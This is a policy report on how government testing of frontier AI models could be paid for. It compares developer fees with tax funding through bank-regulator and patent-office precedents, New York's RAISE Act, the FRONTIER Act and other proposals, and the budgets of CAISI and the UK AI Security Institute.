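Before 2008, a US bank could choose its main supervisor by choosing its charter, the licence under which it operated. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised banks with national charters, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts, which specialised in home loans. A state regulator and a federal agency together supervised banks with state charters. The OCC and OTS got most of their funding from fees on the banks they supervised, based largely on each bank's assets. When a bank changed its charter,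 its fees went to the new regulator.

Countrywide Financial, then the largest US mortgage lender, switched regulators in March 2007, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Mortgage losses brought it close to failure within a year, and Bank of America bought it in 2008.

Washington Mutual was the largest bank overseen by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). In 2011, a Senate subcommittee led by Carl Levin and Tom Coburn reported that the bank had supplied 12% to 15% of the agency's revenue. OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies there from 2004 to 2008, but their superiors took no public enforcement action over the bank's lending. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in US history.

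Washington Mutual supplied a smaller share of its regulator's income than the 20% that each of five frontier developers would supply under equal fees. The bank could also switch regulators, which a reactor operator can't do without moving or closing the reactor. An agency that loses a payer can raise fees on the remaining firms if they can't leave, but if they can, higher fees may drive more of them away.

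The fees may have reinforced the OTS's leniency, but they do not fully explain it. Its leaders already favoured light regulation on principle, and even a tax-funded agency would want to keep its largest bank for prestige and influence. Firms also collapsed in 2008 under other regulators, some of which were tax-funded.

Better evidence comes from state-chartered banks, many of which state and federal examiners inspect in turn. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used this rotation to compare supervisors of the same bank. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and bank failure rates were higher in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones. This would fit the idea that fees make regulators lenient, because state regulators typically charge the banks, while the Federal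 Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation do not charge for these examinations. But the paper linked the difference mostly to the states' greater concern for local economic conditions and partly to their resources. It found no support for explanations based on regulators' self-interest, such as hopes of a job at a bank.

Congress treated banks' ability to choose their regulator as a problem. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, it abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, moved most of its work to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and restricted charter switching by banks in trouble with their regulators. It left the OCC's fees in place. Letting AI developers choose among several licensed testers would give them an option similar to the one Congress limited for banks.

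### What US agencies' fees have in common

US agencies collected $571.6 billion in user fees in 2022, more than three times as much as 20 years earlier. Lietzan, a law professor at the University of Missouri, found hundreds of fee programs at 52 agencies and interviewed officials at seven of them. Her advice to policymakers, summarised in *User Fees Imposed by Federal Agencies* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), includes looking for ways a fee might distort the agency's decisions or the behaviour of the people who pay it.

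The strongest evidence of distortion that Lietzan's report cites comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. The office is funded entirely by fees and collects most of them after it grants a patent, because owners must pay to keep patents in force. Legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found that this made the office more likely to grant patents. The effect was stronger for kinds of technology whose owners usually renew their patents, for large applicants, and when the office appeared short of money. An AI tester that earned more from models that passed would have the same incentive. The nuclear and platform fees don't create it as directly, because what a company owes does not depend on a favourable finding.

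Lietzan also examined the usual arguments for fees. Economists say that a price leads people to use a service only when they value it more than it costs to provide. People also tend to think it's fair for those who benefit to pay. She found that both arguments support charging for a passport or a park ticket, but not charging an assessment that covers the general cost of regulating an industry. A company doesn't choose how much regulation to buy, and the public receives much of the benefit. Supporters of an assessment on AI developers therefore have to rely on their other arguments, about risk and testing capacity.

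In 1987, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) said that a compulsory inspection can count as a benefit to the company that pays for it if the inspection reduces the costs or risks that the company imposes on others. This definition favors fee programs because it could cover almost any safety regulation.

Lietzan finds that agencies that depend on fees for all or most of their income can have trouble predicting their revenue, and she suggests that some need a reserve like the FDA's. Their staff may also be reluctant to grant waivers that would benefit the public, because the agency must pay to administer them. In its work on regulatory fees, GAO pointed out that agencies can't always withhold a service until a company pays. A safety regulator that refused to inspect a dangerous facility because of an unpaid bill would endanger the public.

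Some arrangements reduce the pressure on individual decisions. Lietzan notes that the FDA and patent office staff whose salaries come from fees don't forecast costs or set the fees. Congress can add another check by requiring an appropriation before an agency spends the money, as it does with drug fees. The audit board's experience shows, however, that an outside body with control over a regulator's budget can also use it to weaken the regulator.

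In December 2023, ACUS adopted 11 recommendations based on the report. ACUS's *User Fees* (2023) asks Congress and agencies to consider whether a fee might improperly influence decisions or appear to do so. The appearance matters because even a regulator that makes sound decisions needs the public to believe its findings. ACUS also advises agencies to explain how they calculate and spend fees, and to involve the public early, when they forecast costs and draft budgets.

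ACUS did not address whether the Constitution limits Congress's power to let an agency raise its own money. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its budget from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. Lietzan cautioned that this arrangement differs from a user fee. She thinks the constitutional questions are most serious when an agency can collect and spend fees indefinitely without further action by Congress, especially if it also has broad freedom to design its own programs.

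## Which laws and proposals would charge AI developers?

From 1 January 2027, New York will charge the largest AI developers for the cost of regulating them. The money will pay for an office that collects and reviews safety reports but has no legal duty to test models. The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would charge a fee that covers only a register of developers. A framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026 comes closest to a fee for government testing, but she had not introduced it as a bill by the end of November.

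### New York's charge on large developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had no fee when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's AI safety law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it in December after she and its sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on changes, which the legislature made through a second bill. The changes added a fee, which California's law does not have, and removed a ban on releasing any model that the developer itself judged unreasonably dangerous. Lawmakers had already dropped a requirement for outside audits.

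The fee falls on "large frontier developers". The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory inside a large company would pay, while an independent one with an identical model might not. The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities, and Empire AI, a research consortium.

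The law also requires smaller frontier developers to publish a report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents, but they owe no fee. The large developers will therefore pay for the supervision of their smaller competitors, much as drug companies that pay FDA's application fee cover the cost of reviewing exempt drugs.

Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York State unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the charge. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners, meaning anyone who owns at least 5% of a private company or at least 50% of a public one. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

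The Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York, will run the scheme. It must divide the cost among large developers in "pro rata shares", but section 1428 does not specify the basis for calculating them. If the office cost $6 million a year and three developers qualified, with revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, equal shares would be $2 million each. Shares based on revenue would be $3.6 million, $1.8 million and $600,000. The department could also base shares on computing power or the number of models, and each choice would favour a different company.

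The department already recovers much of its budget from the banks and insurers it supervises, so it has experience calculating fees like these. It may still face a legal challenge over its method, as the European Commission did over its platform fee. New York could reduce that risk by putting its formula in a formal regulation before it sends bills.

Section 1428 sets no maximum charge, but the department may recover only the "operating expenses, including all direct and indirect costs" of administering the RAISE Act. Indirect costs would normally include a share of office space and legal staff, which a developer can't reduce by asking for less work.

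The penalties are small for companies of this size. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct false information. That is $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of the lowest revenue at which a company has to pay the fee. The daily fine does not apply to late payment. A company that files on time but doesn't pay faces a penalty equal to the amount it owes, and the wording doesn't make clear whether it owes this in addition to the original bill. The ban on operating without paying is a much stronger threat if the state is willing to enforce it against a company whose products New Yorkers use every day.

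### What the New York office will do

The fee pays for a new office inside the department, and the office's duties mostly concern documents. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The office must review the reports and may pass them to other agencies.

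Every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of frontier models. They can follow a different schedule if the office agrees. From January 2028 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents and suggestions for changing the law. It will also publish a list of the developers that have filed statements.

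None of these tasks requires the office to run a model, and the reporting provisions don't entitle it to access one. Developers test their own models under frameworks they write, then publish summaries of the results. If a large developer breaks its framework or fails to publish what the law requires, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. State officials could question a developer about its published results, but they would have no test results of their own to compare them with.

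Paying for state testers would probably take a new law. The department might argue that the fee can cover testing as a cost of administering the current law, because it can't tell whether a developer's risk summary is accurate without an independent test. This argument is weak because the law requires developers to report and publish, not to submit models, so a developer could refuse access and contest the charge. The department can also make further rules, but MultiState's account mentions only additional reporting and publication requirements.

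The office's limited role helps keep it independent. It does not approve models, so developers have no decision to hurry and no reason to bargain for review deadlines like FDA's. The office also cannot raise its income by reaching findings that developers like. But the number of payers is small. If only Meta and the five developers that have testing agreements with CAISI paid, in equal shares, each would supply a sixth of the office's fee income. Losing one would not threaten the wider department, which has many banks and insurers to charge, but the remaining five would each pay 20% more for the same office.

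### The FRONTIER Act's registration fee

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June.

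The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license the private assessors that the largest developers would have to hire.

The fee is in the bill's registration provisions, which closely resemble New York's section 1428. A large developer would file a disclosure statement each year, with almost the same information about owners and contacts as New York requires, and could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing and paying the fee. The duty would start a year after the bill became law or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer, whichever was later.

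New York can charge for administering the whole RAISE Act, but the federal fee must be "sufficient to offset the expenses of administering this subsection", which covers only registration and disclosure. That work consists of receiving statements, checking them and publishing a list of the companies that have filed. If it took two officials at a total cost of $500,000 a year and ten companies registered, each would owe about $50,000. The fees would total one-twentieth of CAISI's current $10 million budget.

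The bill contains no other fee and no money for government testing. Taxes would have to fund the Under Secretary's larger tasks, including writing the framework rules within 180 days, overseeing the assessors and reviewing every incident report developers submit.

Taxes would also have to pay for the work that comes closest to testing. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. If the department had published relevant methods, the Secretary would have to apply them in a technical assessment before issuing a final order. This would take considerable expertise and probably access to the model. The bill gives the government access to assessors' reports and supporting materials, but does not require developers to hand their models to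 government testers.

The fee also might not give the department more to spend. The bill requires the Under Secretary to collect the money but doesn't authorize the office to keep it, so the money would normally go to the Treasury. In that case, the fee would reimburse taxpayers for the register, but the office's budget would still depend on Congress. The bill also has no formula for dividing the cost among developers, or even loose wording like New York's.

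### Who would pay under the federal bill

The FRONTIER Act defines large companies differently from New York. A company and its affiliates must together have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. The company must also have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

The federal and New York fees can fall on different companies. For example, a start-up with $200 million of revenue last year that spent $3 billion on its models over three years would pay the federal fee but not New York's. An established software company with $5 billion of annual revenue that trained a frontier model for $400 million would pay New York's fee but not the federal one. The federal test tracks frontier development more closely, because a company can spend billions developing dangerous capabilities before it earns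 much from them.

A spending test is harder to apply than a revenue test. Companies report revenue under established accounting rules, but "AI-related development expenditures" has no standard definition outside the bill. The bill's definition includes money for training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether the company counts it as a current expense or spreads it over several years. A cloud company that trains models on its own chips would have to assign a cost to that computing. Developers near the threshold would have a reason to dispute the figure. A fee of this size would hardly justify a lawsuit, but the other duties imposed on large developers might.

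The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If models became much cheaper to train, more of the dangerous models could come from companies that fall below the thresholds and so neither pay nor register.

The penalties are stronger than New York's. A company that operated without a current statement, gave false information or paid late would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a full year.

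### Congress could also cancel New York's fee

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. These three areas cover most of the RAISE Act. The effect on New York's charge is less certain. A fee might not count as such an obligation, and developers and the state could disagree about whether a law already in force is "new". But if New York could no longer enforce the reporting duties, its office would have few costs left to charge for. Trahan's office has said that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of New York, California and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

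The bill would then replace a state fee that funds general oversight with a federal fee that funds a register. Developers would pay one regulator instead of several, which is the usual argument for national rules. The industry could pay less in total for oversight, even though the federal regulator would have more to do.

By mid-September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats won the November elections and will control both chambers from January 2027. The current Congress ends then, and sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it hasn't passed.

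Trahan may do so without Obernolte. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that she was rewriting the bill and that he had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so New York would have a better chance of keeping its charge. The reported changes also include broader incident reporting and new audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. These would give the Under Secretary more work, but none of the reported changes concerns the fee.

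### Tax money for testing in the original draft

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have funded government testing with tax money. It would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorized $100 million a year for it for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The centre would have evaluated AI systems, monitored progress in the field and written voluntary standards.

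An authorization of $100 million would be ten times CAISI's current budget, but Congress could later appropriate less or nothing. The June draft would keep the centre's standards voluntary. A fee for tests would then discourage companies from volunteering, which may be one reason to prefer taxes unless Congress makes testing compulsory.

### Fees in return for a charter

Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed a National AI Charter Act that would require every AI company to obtain a public charter, modeled on those of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), charter fees would fund a new National AI Charter Authority, which would oversee the companies and manage federal testing. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities and receive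 federal approval before release.

Jayapal's plan goes further than US drug regulation by having the government also provide the place where the test happens. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, and their fees mostly pay FDA staff to examine the results. Secure facilities and large amounts of computing power would make the plan much more expensive than New York's office, so the charter fees would have to be far higher than either of the charges described above.

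The amount and the formula are still undecided. Companies would need to renew their charters every ten years. If ten companies each paid $20 million on receiving their charters, the authority would collect $200 million in the first year and little for the next nine. Annual payments of $2 million from each company would raise the same total over ten years and match the authority's costs much better. FDA likewise raises most of its drug fee income through annual charges.

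Congress would charter companies worth $1 billion or more, which include almost all frontier developers, and the authority would approve only smaller ones. If only the authority's applicants paid fees, small companies would fund the testing of large ones, so a workable version would also have to charge the companies Congress charters.

Jayapal's plan would recreate some of the conditions that shaped drug fees. Companies would be waiting for approval from an authority they fund, and would have good reason to press for deadlines in return for higher payments. A bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise the authority, but advisers can't do much about pressure that comes through the budget. Unlike US banks before 2008, though, developers could not switch regulators.

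The fee is a small part of Jayapal's ambitious plan, which would also stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and require them to recognise unions and put a union representative on each board. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is impossible to say how many would pay. Opponents of the other provisions would probably reject the whole plan, even if they supported testing fees.

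### California and the European Union

Early versions of California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have created a state Frontier Model Division and let it charge developers for its costs. The division would mainly have written guidance and received companies' safety certifications. Legislators removed the division before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed. The AI safety law that California adopted in 2025 does not include a developer fee.

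Unlike New York, the EU has the power to test models. Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require developers to provide access. The Act did not include a fee on developers for this work. Makers of some high-risk AI systems pay for certification, but that money goes to the body that assesses the product. The omission doesn't reflect a general objection to such fees, since the Commission charges online platforms for supervision.

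### What developers have said about paying

Anthropic has proposed mandatory evaluation in which developers pay the evaluators directly. In October the company was privately pitching a draft bill to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess both the developer and its frontier models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The reported terms don't include a payment to the government.

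Commerce would still depend on the evaluators, who would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. It would need technical staff to judge whether the evidence justified going to court, and the developer's payment would not cover their salaries.

Anthropic told Reuters that the bill reflected proposals it had published earlier in the year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would override some state laws, including California's. If it also overrode New York's law, a developer that now faces a compulsory charge would instead pay an evaluator under a contract it negotiated.

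OpenAI's request for more public money for CAISI leaves open whether the company would also accept a fee. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September that outside auditing already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. Developers may prefer auditing to a government fee because they can negotiate the price, keep some control over who sees confidential material, and avoid setting a precedent for a charge that a legislature could later increase. The support Liccardo described is for audits and does not imply that developers would agree to fund a public tester.

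The table compares the two fees, the charter plan and the two proposals that would fund evaluation without a fee.

| Law or proposal | Who pays | How the cost is divided | Amount | What the money may pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | "Pro rata", with the basis undefined | The cost of administering the law | Registration, incident reports, risk summaries and an annual report |
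| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | No formula | Enough to offset the cost of the register | Registration and disclosure |
| National AI Charter Act, a framework | Companies with federal AI charters | No formula yet | Not yet set | The charter authority, including federal testing |
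| Great American AI Act, a draft | Taxpayers | General taxation | $100 million a year authorized for 2027 to 2029 | CAISI, including its evaluations |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers, which pay their own evaluators | By contract | Negotiated, and independent of the result | Private evaluation of the developer and its models |

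## How well does tax funding work for government model testing?

Britain and the United States both pay for government model testing out of taxes, with very different results. The UK's AI Security Institute has several times the money and staff of its American counterpart, CAISI, and developers credit it with finding flaws in their models. CAISI's appropriation stayed the same for three years, and in 2026 the White House forced out its director and stopped it from publishing its model assessments. Neither body depends on developers for its budget, so the source of funding can't explain the difference.

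### CAISI's budget

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives CAISI's budget as $15 million. Congress appropriated only $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The other $5 million comes from a $10 million loan that the Technology Modernization Fund gave CAISI to spend over 2025 and 2026. Sexton's source for the budget figure is the Institute for Progress, a think tank whose table splits the loan evenly between the two years.

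| Year to 30 September | Appropriation | Loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | None | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| 2026 | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| 2027, as requested | $27 million | None | $27 million |

Even the $10 million for 2026 was a maximum. The explanatory statement for that year's spending law, as quoted by the budget news service Federal Budget IQ, sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

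For 2027, NIST asked for $16 million on top of a base of $11 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The request includes 34 new posts, though pay and benefits would take less than a third of the increase in the first year. The base and increase add up to $27 million, but another NIST document, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives a total of $28 million.

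By June the House's version of the budget gave NIST's laboratories $725 million, 14% less than in 2026, so expanding CAISI would mean deeper cuts to other research. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working on a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. When Congress is late passing a budget, agencies normally continue at the previous year's rate, which for CAISI would be about $10 million, a third less than it had in 2026 with the loan.

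### How far the money goes

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's appropriation would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing. Developers rarely disclose what they spend on safety testing, but their total spending gives a sense of scale. A company that just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold has spent $1 billion on AI development in three years, an average of $333 million a year, or 33 times CAISI's appropriation.

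Federal pay makes the gap harder to close. NIST's request budgets $143,913 or $169,279 for each new research scientist or senior specialist in cyberattack. IFP assumed $195,200 for a typical technical employee, near the top of the normal federal scale, and thought senior researchers would need more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that the people who can test models could easily earn more at private companies. He wants to attract them for temporary "tours of duty". CAISI has recruited some prominent researchers despite the pay, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

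Estimates of what CAISI needs vary widely. IFP estimated that a limited version would cost $26 million a year, close to NIST's request, and that one able to do everything in the administration's AI plan would cost $84 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own secure computing facilities, at $67 million to $155 million a year plus $155 million to $275 million to set it up. These figures come from groups that want a bigger CAISI, and IFP consulted evaluation organisations when it made its estimate. But the administration also requested 80% more than CAISI had in 2026, even counting the loan, so advocates aren't the only ones who think CAISI needs more money.

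### The case for taxes

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. Early warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon comes close to being a public good. If one hospital paid for the warning, every other hospital would be safer too, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Voluntary funding would therefore pay for too little testing.

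Taxes solve this problem by making everyone contribute. A compulsory fee on developers would solve it too. The public-good argument is therefore a reason not to rely on voluntary payments, but it doesn't settle whether taxpayers or developers should pay.

The argument that testers should be free to choose their work is more specific to taxes. IFP says the government needs a team that can "produce answers the market won't", such as whether foreign AI models contain hidden backdoors that would make them unsafe in critical infrastructure. CAISI has tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which would have been very unlikely to pay an American agency for the tests. A transactional fee would raise no money for such work. An assessment could cover it, but American companies would then be paying to test their rivals' products.

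Tax funding also means that no developer can threaten the tester's budget, so the tester can confirm or contradict a company's claims without a financial interest in the answer. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026 because of its hacking ability, some people dismissed the decision as publicity. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that the UK institute then found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours.

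Car safety testing is a precedent for government model testing. Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of the Associated Press report on CAISI, describes how the US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the damage and publishes the data. The agency buys its test cars from dealers and doesn't need the manufacturer's permission. CAISI can test a released model in much the same way, but public money can't buy it access to an unreleased one.

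### Pressure from the White House

Tax funding left CAISI exposed to interference from the people who run the government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* lists three examples from 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns after four days as director. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director.

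Some of the objections came from the president's own party. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI resume publication (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that its published findings helped other researchers and had drawn public attention to security weaknesses in Chinese models.

The ban also undermined the administration's own case for more money. NIST justified the 2027 increase by forecasting how many reports on frontier models CAISI would publish each year.

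| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the increase | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Without it | 4 | 4 | 5 |

While the ban lasts, the number will be zero whatever Congress appropriates.

CAISI's tests also seem to have had little influence on the government's biggest decision about a model that year. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which effectively suspended access to Fable worldwide. According to Sexton, officials acted after another company found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted members of the administration who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. CAISI seems to have tested Fable only days before the restrictions. The government later lifted them without saying what had changed.

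A fee probably wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the White House acted through appointments, supervision and its control of publication, and didn't need to cut the budget. Fees fund the US audit board, but its political overseers still cut its budget and its members' pay. Fee funding protects a tester from its political superiors only if the law also limits their power over its leaders and reports.

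Some people told the Associated Press that moving AI safety officials closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since Congress and the White House are more likely to fund work they use. But the same ties that brought in more money would make the centre less independent, and a developer on good terms with the president might gain more influence over it than it would by paying any fee.

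### No law of its own

In most of these disputes, CAISI's legal status matters more than its source of funding. No statute established it or defines its duties, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, criticises CAISI for being neither "authorized by statute" nor properly funded. The institute worries that a future Democratic administration could use the centre for its own purposes.

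CAISI also has no power to require a test. President Biden issued an order making developers test their models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing military supplies, but President Trump withdrew it in 2025. Ball and Frazier doubt that the act could support compulsory testing now. Its main powers concern contracts and production for national defence. Its information-gathering provisions are meant for finding weak points in industry, such as gaps in supply chains, and don't fit forcing a developer to hand over a model.

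Members of both parties have tried to make CAISI permanent. In February 2026, two senators from each party revived a bill that had cleared a Senate committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Representative Obernolte, who sponsored the House version, said it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. The House science committee approved his bill unanimously in June, but neither chamber had passed it by the November elections.

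Obernolte's bill would authorize $20 million a year, although he thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment to raise the amount but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources gave another reason, that House rules prevented the bill from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not guarantee its funding, and a president could still replace the director unless the law prevented it.

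### The UK institute

The UK institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. It says it had about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff by 2025. That budget matches Transformer's report that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, counting the loan. Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

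The UK AI Security Institute has more predictable funding than its US counterpart. The UK's 2025 Spending Review set day-to-day budgets until March 2029 for government departments, including the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers can still move money within the department, but the institute can plan its hiring without waiting for a new vote every autumn. It also has more freedom over pay. In 2025 it advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000, roughly half of which was a special allowance on top of the civil service salary.

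The UK institute's extra money seems to have produced more useful work. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, and none that CAISI found. This is only a rough comparison, because developers choose what goes into these reports and CAISI may pass on its most serious findings through classified channels. But the result is embarrassing for CAISI, because it does the testing for both companies' home government.

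The institute also has influence within government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. This closeness could also expose it to political pressure. After Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, the new government kept the institute but renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security.

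The UK institute's legal position is no stronger than CAISI's. It is part of a government department and relies on developers to provide their models. Labour ministers said in 2024 that they would put it on a statutory footing, but it still has no direct regulatory powers. Its record shows that a tax-funded tester can do well when governments want it to. No government hostile to its work has yet come to power, so nobody knows how well it would do under one.

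### Keeping up with more models

Appropriations are slow to fund new work. NIST officials were already preparing the 2028 request in June 2026, more than 15 months before that fiscal year would begin. According to IFP, the administration wrote its 2027 request before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that alarmed officials that spring. It had not secured the money it requested by mid-November.

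As the number of participating developers rose from two in 2024 to five in 2026, CAISI's appropriation per developer fell from $5 million to $2 million, before subtracting the cost of testing Chinese models.

There is little direct evidence of delayed or abandoned tests. In May, NIST counted completed evaluations but did not say how many models the centre had been unable to test. NIST forecasts four published reports a year, too few to cover even one model from each of the five developers. IFP expects that a limited CAISI could run only basic evaluations and would do little to help companies protect their models from theft. These forecasts and judgements are about capacity and don't show that any dangerous model went untested because the money ran out.

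Testing costs rise more slowly than the number of models. IFP's fully funded version of CAISI would spend $24.6 million a year developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million running evaluations and monitoring the field. CAISI can use each test on many models. IFP expects some tests to last for years, but that may be optimistic, because developers are moving from single models to groups of agents that are harder to test. Staff also have to experiment with each new model to bring out its full abilities and read long records of its reasoning. Each release adds to this work, but a fixed appropriation doesn't increase to cover it.

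Officials can find some money during the year. IFP suggests moving funds from other NIST laboratories, borrowing staff from other agencies or selling evaluations to them. It also backs a bill to create a foundation that could accept money from companies and philanthropists for projects such as fellowships. Developers could then support CAISI voluntarily and stop whenever they liked. That would make CAISI somewhat dependent on them, which tax funding avoids, without giving it the steady income of a compulsory fee.

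CAISI already relies on a private company for some of its tests. In October, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark developed through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A tester that can't afford to build all its own tests may use ones from companies with ties to the developers, though Meta's stake doesn't mean this benchmark is biased.

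Fees would get money to CAISI faster, but they would not remove every delay. The FDA has had trouble hiring reviewers even with fee funding, and CAISI would still have to find people willing to work for government pay.

### Who creates the risk

One objection to tax funding is that taxpayers should not pay for risks that companies create. This follows the "polluter pays" rule, which many countries apply to industrial pollution. Charging developers would also include some of the cost of the risk in the price of their products.

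Developers' existing taxes are a weak argument against user fees, because corporate tax depends on profit rather than risk. A developer that spends more than it earns may pay little or no income tax while it trains its most dangerous models, and a profitable software company that builds no frontier models may pay far more.

The national security argument for tax funding is stronger, at least for some tests. Studying Chinese models informs US defence and trade policy, and American developers did not create the risk from those models. Taxpayers fund other intelligence about foreign technology on the same grounds. The objection to tax funding is stronger for tests of an American company's model just before its release, because the company created the risk and learns what to fix.

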